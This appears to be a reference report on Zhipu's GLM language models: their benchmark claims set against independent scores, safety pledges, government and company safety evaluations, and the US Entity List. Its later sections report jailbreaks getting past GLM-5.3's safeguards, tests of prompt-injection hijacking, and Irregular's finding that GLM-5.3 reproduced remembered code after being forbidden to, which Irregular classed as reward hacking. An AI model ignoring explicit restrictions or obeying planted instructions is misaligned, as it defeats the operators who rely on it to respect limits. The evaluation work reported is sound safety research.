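The report's only safety result is GLM-4.5's score of 89.9 on SafetyBench, a set of 11,435 multiple-choice questions. GPT-4.1 scored 89.7. GLM-4.5's lowest category score was 77.4, for unfairness and bias. Because the questions are multiple-choice, the results show how well a model recognises safe answers but don't show whether it will refuse a harmful request.

### GLM-4.6 against Claude Sonnet 4

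Zhipu released GLM-4.6 on 30 September 2025 with the same number of parameters as GLM-4.5. Zhipu's page for *GLM-4.6* lists a context window of 200,000 tokens, up from 128,000, and the ability to use tools while reasoning. According to the page, the model also uses over 30 per cent fewer tokens per task than GLM-4.5. Using fewer tokens reduces cost and waiting time, which matters in agent work because one task can involve dozens of calls to the model.

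The main evidence for GLM-4.6 was CC-Bench, a head-to-head coding test that Zhipu had built for GLM-4.5 and then extended from 52 tasks to 74 by adding hard ones. All the models worked inside Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for coding agents, on jobs such as building web pages, analysing data and implementing algorithms. The same human expert gave every model the same opening prompt, then guided it in the same way over several rounds until it finished or failed. A model won if it alone completed the task. If both did, the number of tokens they used and the reliability of their tool calls could decide the winner.

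| Against Claude Sonnet 4 | Tasks | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 52 | 40.4% | 9.6% | 50.0% |
| GLM-4.6 | 74 | 48.6% | 9.5% | 41.9% |

Zhipu says on its page that GLM-4.6 "surpasses" Claude Sonnet 4, but the percentages amount to 36 wins and 31 losses. If the two models were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that wide more than 60 per cent of the time. The Decoder's *Zhipu AI GLM-4.6* uses the wording "nearly matches", which is closer to what the test can support. GLM-4.5's 21 wins and 26 losses were no more conclusive.

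The design may also have favoured GLM-4.6 slightly. GLM-4.6 used the fewest tokens of the models compared, so it could win some tasks that Claude Sonnet 4 had also completed. Zhipu also doesn't mention hiding a model's identity from the expert guiding it. But Zhipu published the tasks and full session records, so outsiders can check individual verdicts, which companies rarely allow with their in-house tests.

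Claude Sonnet 4 was four months old when GLM-4.6 came out, and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 at almost the same time. Zhang acknowledged that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a noticeable lead, and Chow reported in *China's Z.ai rolls out GLM-4.6* that GLM-4.6 was weaker in coding. In Zhipu's later figures, GLM-4.6 scored 68.0 on SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs to large existing programs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.2. GLM-4.6 was well ahead, 82.8 to 64.0, on LiveCodeBench, which uses short, self-contained programming puzzles. Performance on the puzzles was evidently a poor guide to performance on the repairs.

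### How the outside scores compare

Artificial Analysis, which independently tests language models, ran GLM-4.6 on several of the benchmarks Zhipu had used. The table compares the scores on Artificial Analysis' *GLM-4.6* page with Zhipu's own, from the model card on Hugging Face's *GLM-4.7* page.

| Test | Zhipu | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 93.9 | 86.0 |
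| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 81.0 | 78.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 17.2 | 14.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 82.8 | 69.5 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard (command-line tasks) | 23.6 | 25.0 |

The outside scores are lower on the first four tests and slightly higher on the last. Some of the gaps are small. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so 7.9 points is a little over two problems, and differences in the number of attempts or the wording of the prompt could account for that. The LiveCodeBench gap is too large for that explanation, but the benchmark gains new problems over time and the two testers may have used different sets. Still, a reader who relied only on Zhipu's numbers would have somewhat overestimated the model in mathematics and science.

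A benchmark score can depend more on the version of the test than on who runs it. Zhipu's figures imply that GLM-4.6 scored 24.5 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, while Artificial Analysis got 49.4 per cent, about twice as much, on version 2.1. Scores from different versions or set-ups do not belong in one ranking.

Outside testing confirms that GLM-4.6 improved on its predecessor. GLM-4.6 scored 56 on version 3.0 of Artificial Analysis's combined index, and GLM-4.5 scored 51, according to Aigazine. The article describes GLM-4.6 as within reach of DeepSeek V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which implies that it was still behind both. That conflicts with Zhipu's description of GLM-4.6 as "the top model developed in China". GLM-4.6 did better on LM Arena, where Zhang reported that it tied for first place with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Voters on that website compare anonymous answers and choose the one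 they prefer, which may not be the more accurate one.

SWE-bench Verified, which Zhipu cited at both launches, has since become a much less reliable benchmark. It consists of 500 reported faults from real software projects on GitHub. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that some of the problems had appeared in models' training data, and that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. GLM-4.5's training data included fault reports and fixes from GitHub, so it may also have contained some of the benchmark's problems. The steady rise in Zhipu's scores, from 64.2 for GLM-4.5 to 77.8 for GLM-5, is therefore weaker evidence of progress than it once seemed.

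### From GLM-4.7 to GLM-5.4

GLM-4.7, released in December 2025, is the same size as GLM-4.6 and improved most on longer tasks. Zhipu's figures, which Ollama reproduces, show gains of 16.5 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 12.9 points on a multilingual version of SWE-bench.

GLM-5 replaced the base model. Hugging Face's *GLM-5* describes the new model as roughly twice the size of GLM-4.5, with 28.5 trillion training tokens instead of 23 trillion. Zhipu also changed the order of post-training, using reinforcement learning first for reasoning, then for agent work, then for general behaviour, with distillation along the way to keep the model from forgetting earlier skills.

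GLM-5 also adopted sparse attention, a method from DeepSeek. Ordinary attention compares each new token with every earlier one, which takes a lot of computation in a long text. Sparse attention uses a small component, the indexer, to select the most relevant earlier tokens, and compares the new token only with those. In GLM-5.2, every four layers share one indexer, which cuts the computation per token by a factor of 2.9 at a length of a million tokens. GLM-5.2 also lets users adjust how much thinking the model does.

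GLM-5.3 kept that base, and Zhipu has explained little about the post-training behind its higher DeepSWE score. The GLM-5.3 card cites the GLM-5 report, published six months earlier, as the technical report. Zhipu also changed SWE-Marathon, one of the benchmarks on the card. It removed some checks against cheating that it said could reject valid work, and used a language model to look for cheating instead. Zhipu disclosed the change, but its score is not strictly comparable with other developers' scores on the original test.

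GLM-5.4 takes the preference for depth in GLM-4.5 a step further. Its "Loop Transformer" runs 28 layers of the GLM-5 base twice for each token. If it keeps all 78 layers, a token passes through 106 layers' worth of computation, about 36 per cent more, with almost no new parameters. Le Fil IA's *Z AI lance GLM-5.4* (2026) explains that Zhipu adapted the existing base by further training, because it believes that looped models trained from scratch lag behind ordinary ones for the same amount of computation. It made three adjustments:

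- Small gates control how much each pass changes each token, which stops the numbers inside the model from growing out of control.
- The second pass reuses most of the stored data from the first and keeps its own only for nearby text, which saves memory.
- It also reuses the indexer's choices.

Zhipu says that GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters according to *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice* (Maier, 2026), matches models with two to three trillion. The only supporting scores come from an experiment on a 30-billion-parameter model, in which looping (running some layers twice) took about 10 per cent more training computation. The smaller model's score rose from 19.2 to 30.4 on AIME 2025, from 47.6 to 56.3 on GPQA Diamond, and from 71.7 to 75.1 on MMLU-Pro. These gains are large for the added computation, but they do not show that a model 25 times the size improves as much, let alone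 that GLM-5.4 matches a model with three trillion parameters.

Early users were not very impressed with GLM-5.4. Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.4*, found its drawings about as good as GLM-5.3's, and TMTPost's *实测智谱GLM5.4｜雷霆大思考* concluded that it reasons at length and is slow. Zhipu appears to have published no technical report on the model by early December 2026, so outsiders cannot yet settle how good it is.

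The GLM line no longer leads the open-weight models. *The Batch*'s *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* called GLM-5.2 the top open model. But by 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro held first place on Artificial Analysis's index, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). GLM-5.4 is not eligible for that position until Zhipu releases its weights.

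## Safety pledges, the US blacklisting and outside safety tests

Zhipu has promised to assess GLM-5.4 before it publishes the weights. It made a similar but broader promise in May 2024, when it was the only Chinese company among the first 16 signatories of the Seoul commitments. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by February 2025.

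### The promise and the missing framework

Each signatory promised to assess the risks of its most advanced models and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. It also promised to explain how it would keep its models below those thresholds, and not to develop or release any model it could not keep below them. Signatories were to publish safety frameworks covering these commitments by the next AI summit, which France hosted in February 2025. Each company chooses its own thresholds and faces no penalty for missing the deadline.

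Zhipu missed the deadline. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, keeps a list of companies' published safety policies, which still included none from Zhipu in late 2025. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Zhipu published no framework for GLM-5.2 either, and none appears to have come out since. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, gave Zhipu a D in its December 2025 safety index, up from an F that July. The highest grade for any company in December was a C+.

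Without published thresholds, outsiders cannot tell whether a release breaks the Seoul promise. Regulation does little to make up for this. China's rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse, according to Graham Webster of Stanford, cited by The Next Web. The White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing models' cyber risks reportedly doesn't cover open models so far. Most of what the public knows about the dangers of GLM models therefore comes from outside tests.

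### CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2

The US government's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, three weeks after the model came out. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the centre downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, so the results are for the model without any filters that Zhipu adds to its hosted service. CAISI used an 8-bit version, apparently the one Zhipu runs for its own customers, and checked its set-up by reproducing Zhipu's scores on two benchmarks.

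The American models ran with their outer filters switched off for the capability tests, so that refusals would not hide their abilities. The table gives some of the scores as percentages.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (turning known browser flaws into attacks) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
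| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school competition mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

Zhipu had called GLM-5.2 the strongest open model on standard coding benchmarks, and CAISI agreed that it probably was. Zhipu had also placed it roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI's software engineering results contradict this. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 19 points below Opus 4.8 and significantly below even the older Opus 4.6. The PortBench result is the strongest evidence because CAISI wrote the test and keeps it private, so no developer can have trained on its tasks. The mathematics scores are too close to 100 to separate the models. CAISI also used a prompt supplied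 by Zhipu for the mathematics tests, and scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it.

To combine the benchmarks, CAISI used a method from the study of school examinations, item response theory. It gives each model $i$ an ability $\theta_i$ and each task $j$ a difficulty $\delta_j$, and estimates both from the results. The probability that the model solves the task is

$$p_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\delta_j)}}$$

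A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. On CAISI's scale, a model 400 points better has ten times the odds, so it would solve the same task about 91 per cent of the time. GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, which was six months older, on this measure. On cyber tasks alone, it matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older. GLM-5.2's skills were uneven, which a single score doesn't show.

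Its safeguards were uneven too. The model refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests about computer attacks, even when the testers added publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards. But it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for a working attack without stating a malicious purpose. In biology, it answered sensitive questions less often than the other Chinese models tested but much more often than the American ones.

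GLM-5.2 did better at resisting hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email, calendar entry or document that an agent will read. None of the 31 public attacks CAISI tried succeeded. When an automated system tailored attacks to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than other open models but not as long as the closed American ones. That comparison covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering the attack.

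The nonprofit SaferAI judged GLM-5.2 more harshly. According to The Next Web, the model refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking or in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish its hacking benchmark. These results are compatible with CAISI's if SaferAI's tasks were more like those in ExploitBench than like CAISI's openly malicious requests. GLM-5.2's refusals seem to depend on the stated purpose of a request, which a user can easily leave out.

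CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), later found that the safeguards of Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting such work either.

AISI also tested how well GLM-5.2 could carry out cyberattacks. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on 70 short tasks. AISI then tested it on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older, and cost an estimated $46 per run, compared with $85 for Opus 4.5. The network had no active defenders, so a real one could be harder to attack.

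AISI estimated the lag behind closed models at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. The practical lag for an attacker may be even shorter, because filters restrict access to the hacking capabilities of the best closed models but not to those of GLM-5.2.

### GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay

On 14 August 2026 Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for about two weeks. It considered the model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it wanted more time for tests and safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Zhipu's model card for *GLM-5.3* calls the cyber skills "emergent" and says they developed faster than the company had expected, but Axios reports that Zhipu had trained the model on cyber tasks specifically to improve these skills.

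A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly delaying the release of weights on safety grounds. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes that view and lists the protections Zhipu said it had added: filters for risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training comes with the downloaded weights. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* describes a "trusted access" scheme, under which only selected partners and verified users could at first use the most sensitive functions. That restriction also cannot be enforced on people who run the weights themselves.

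The delay was progress on the Seoul promise to assess models before release. It gave security partners time to examine the model and perhaps repair some flaws. But Zhipu had not published a threshold, so nobody outside the company could check whether the test results justified withholding the weights permanently.

In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open model yet for cyber tasks and put it about four months behind the leading American systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the gap was six to seven months on the research group Epoch AI's cyber index. These estimates are close to those for GLM-5.2, even though GLM-5.3 was far better at attacks, so the closed models had evidently improved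 about as fast.

Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation on 30 October. It found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Zhipu also reports in its model card that scores on such tests more than doubled.

Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 attracted the most attention. AsiaOne reports that the model produced working attacks in 12 per cent of attempts, compared with 14 per cent for Anthropic's restricted Mythos model. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious hackers could do,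 though they acknowledged that it could also help defenders.

Anthropic competes with Zhipu and would benefit if customers saw open Chinese models as dangerous. But its capability result is credible, because CAISI's estimate of a four-month lag fits the interval between Mythos Preview in April and GLM-5.3 in August. CAISI may also be biased, since it belongs to the Commerce Department, which put Zhipu on the Entity List. The British and Japanese institutes have less at stake, and their findings on the two models support the same conclusion. The safeguards comparison relies more on Anthropic alone, but its exact percentages matter little because anyone with the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing.

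The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks, each with several interdependent stages. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded so far for an open model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. Counting an attack as completed after one success in many attempts is generous, but an attacker can also try many times.

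In a separate test by Irregular, GLM-5.3 had to find flaws that the testers had planted in open-source software. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that code recalled from training contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Sometimes the recalled code gave the model an early clue, and sometimes it only confirmed what the model had already found. Recalling code didn't break the test's rules, but it means that the success rate probably overstates how well GLM-5.3 would find flaws in unfamiliar software. Irregular has also seen closed models recall code in this way.

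When Irregular explicitly forbade the model to reproduce code from memory, it repeatedly did so anyway and reached correct answers that way. Irregular classed this as reward hacking. This may be the more useful result for ordinary users, because a company that gives an agent access to its systems relies on it to respect restrictions.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, objected in October 2026 that nobody had publicly traced a serious attack to GLM-5.3. He is right that laboratory results do not measure actual harm. But the lack of known attacks is weak evidence of safety, because the weights had then been out for less than ten weeks and investigators would struggle to identify a model that an attacker ran on a private machine.

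The models also have benefits. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks supporters overstate the importance of such cases, because a hospital can't change tactics in a week the way a criminal group can.

None of these published findings concerns GLM-4.6. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a newer base model, and post-training alone made GLM-5.3 score more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on attack tests. GLM-4.6 may well be much less capable than either, and its safeguards may be better or worse. Anyone still running it would have to test it separately.

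### The Entity List rule of January 2025

On 16 January 2025 the US Commerce Department added ten Zhipu companies to the Entity List, including the parent company, the Qingyan business and subsidiaries in Hangzhou, Shanghai and Shenzhen. According to the Federal Register notice (2025), the ten "advance the People's Republic of China's military modernization" by developing and integrating advanced AI research.

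The licence requirement covers American goods, software and technology, and some foreign products that rely on American technology. The department reviews applications with a "presumption of denial", which means it will normally refuse them.

To blacklist a company, the US government needs "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the company has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. This standard is much lower than proof in court. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, adds companies to the list by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one. It did not have to consult the public before adding Zhipu.

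The published notice gives one sentence of reasons for all ten companies. It doesn't identify any contract, military customer or weapon, or explain what each company did. The government may have better evidence that it keeps secret, but the public record shows only that US officials reached this conclusion. It doesn't show whether Zhipu worked directly for the Chinese military or merely did research that the military could use. Zhipu objected that the decision had no factual basis and said that it would not substantially affect the business. ChatGLM-6B's licence banned military use, but the ban applied only to Zhipu's users, so it doesn't show whether Zhipu itself did military work.

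The rule only restricts what people send to Zhipu, so Americans may still download GLM models, as CAISI did. Zhipu can generally still use published open-source software. The rule also does not prohibit investment in the company, although other US laws may restrict it.

### Chips, shares and money since the listing

The rule directly affects Zhipu's supplies, above all chips. Zhipu trained GLM-130B on Nvidia A100 processors in mid-2022, a few months before Washington stopped sales of such chips to all of China, so by 2025 it already could not freely buy Nvidia's best products. The Entity List added a barrier to buying weaker chips, such as the H20, that Nvidia designed for Chinese customers and that unlisted rivals could buy whenever Washington allowed the sales.

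Zhipu has since adapted its models to Chinese chips. GLM-4.6 could run on processors from Cambricon and Moore Threads, and GLM-5 also supported Huawei's. The Entity List gave Zhipu an obvious reason to adapt, but probably not the only one. Chinese policy encouraged every developer to rely less on Nvidia, and DeepSeek, which was not on the list, released a model in September 2025 with support for Huawei and Cambricon chips. Support for a chip means only that a finished model can run on it. Training a large model is harder, and a company can train on one make of chip and serve customers on another.

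In February 2026, when GLM-5 came out, Zhipu ran short of computing capacity. Its place on the US Entity List may have worsened the shortage by limiting its choice of suppliers. Demand for a popular new model can also cause shortages at companies that face no export restrictions, and the wider controls on China would have limited Zhipu even if it had never been listed. Nobody outside the company can say how much each factor contributed.

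The share listing in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026 is even harder to connect to the rule. Zhipu needed money for computing with or without the rule, and MiniMax, a Chinese rival that was not blacklisted, went public there a day later. CAISI values Zhipu at $7 billion when it listed and $65 billion on 17 July, more than 600 times its 2025 revenue of $105 million. KrASIA reports that the share price had risen even more by late June, by over 2,000 per cent, so the shares may have lost more than half their value in the following weeks.

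By July Zhipu was planning a second listing in Shanghai, and in September 2026 it obtained further financing. The Entity List has not cut Zhipu off from investors, but fundraising is a poor measure of the rule's effect, because a company with plenty of capital can still be unable to buy the processors it wants. Zhipu also has to spend some of its capital on making its models work on several kinds of substitute processors.
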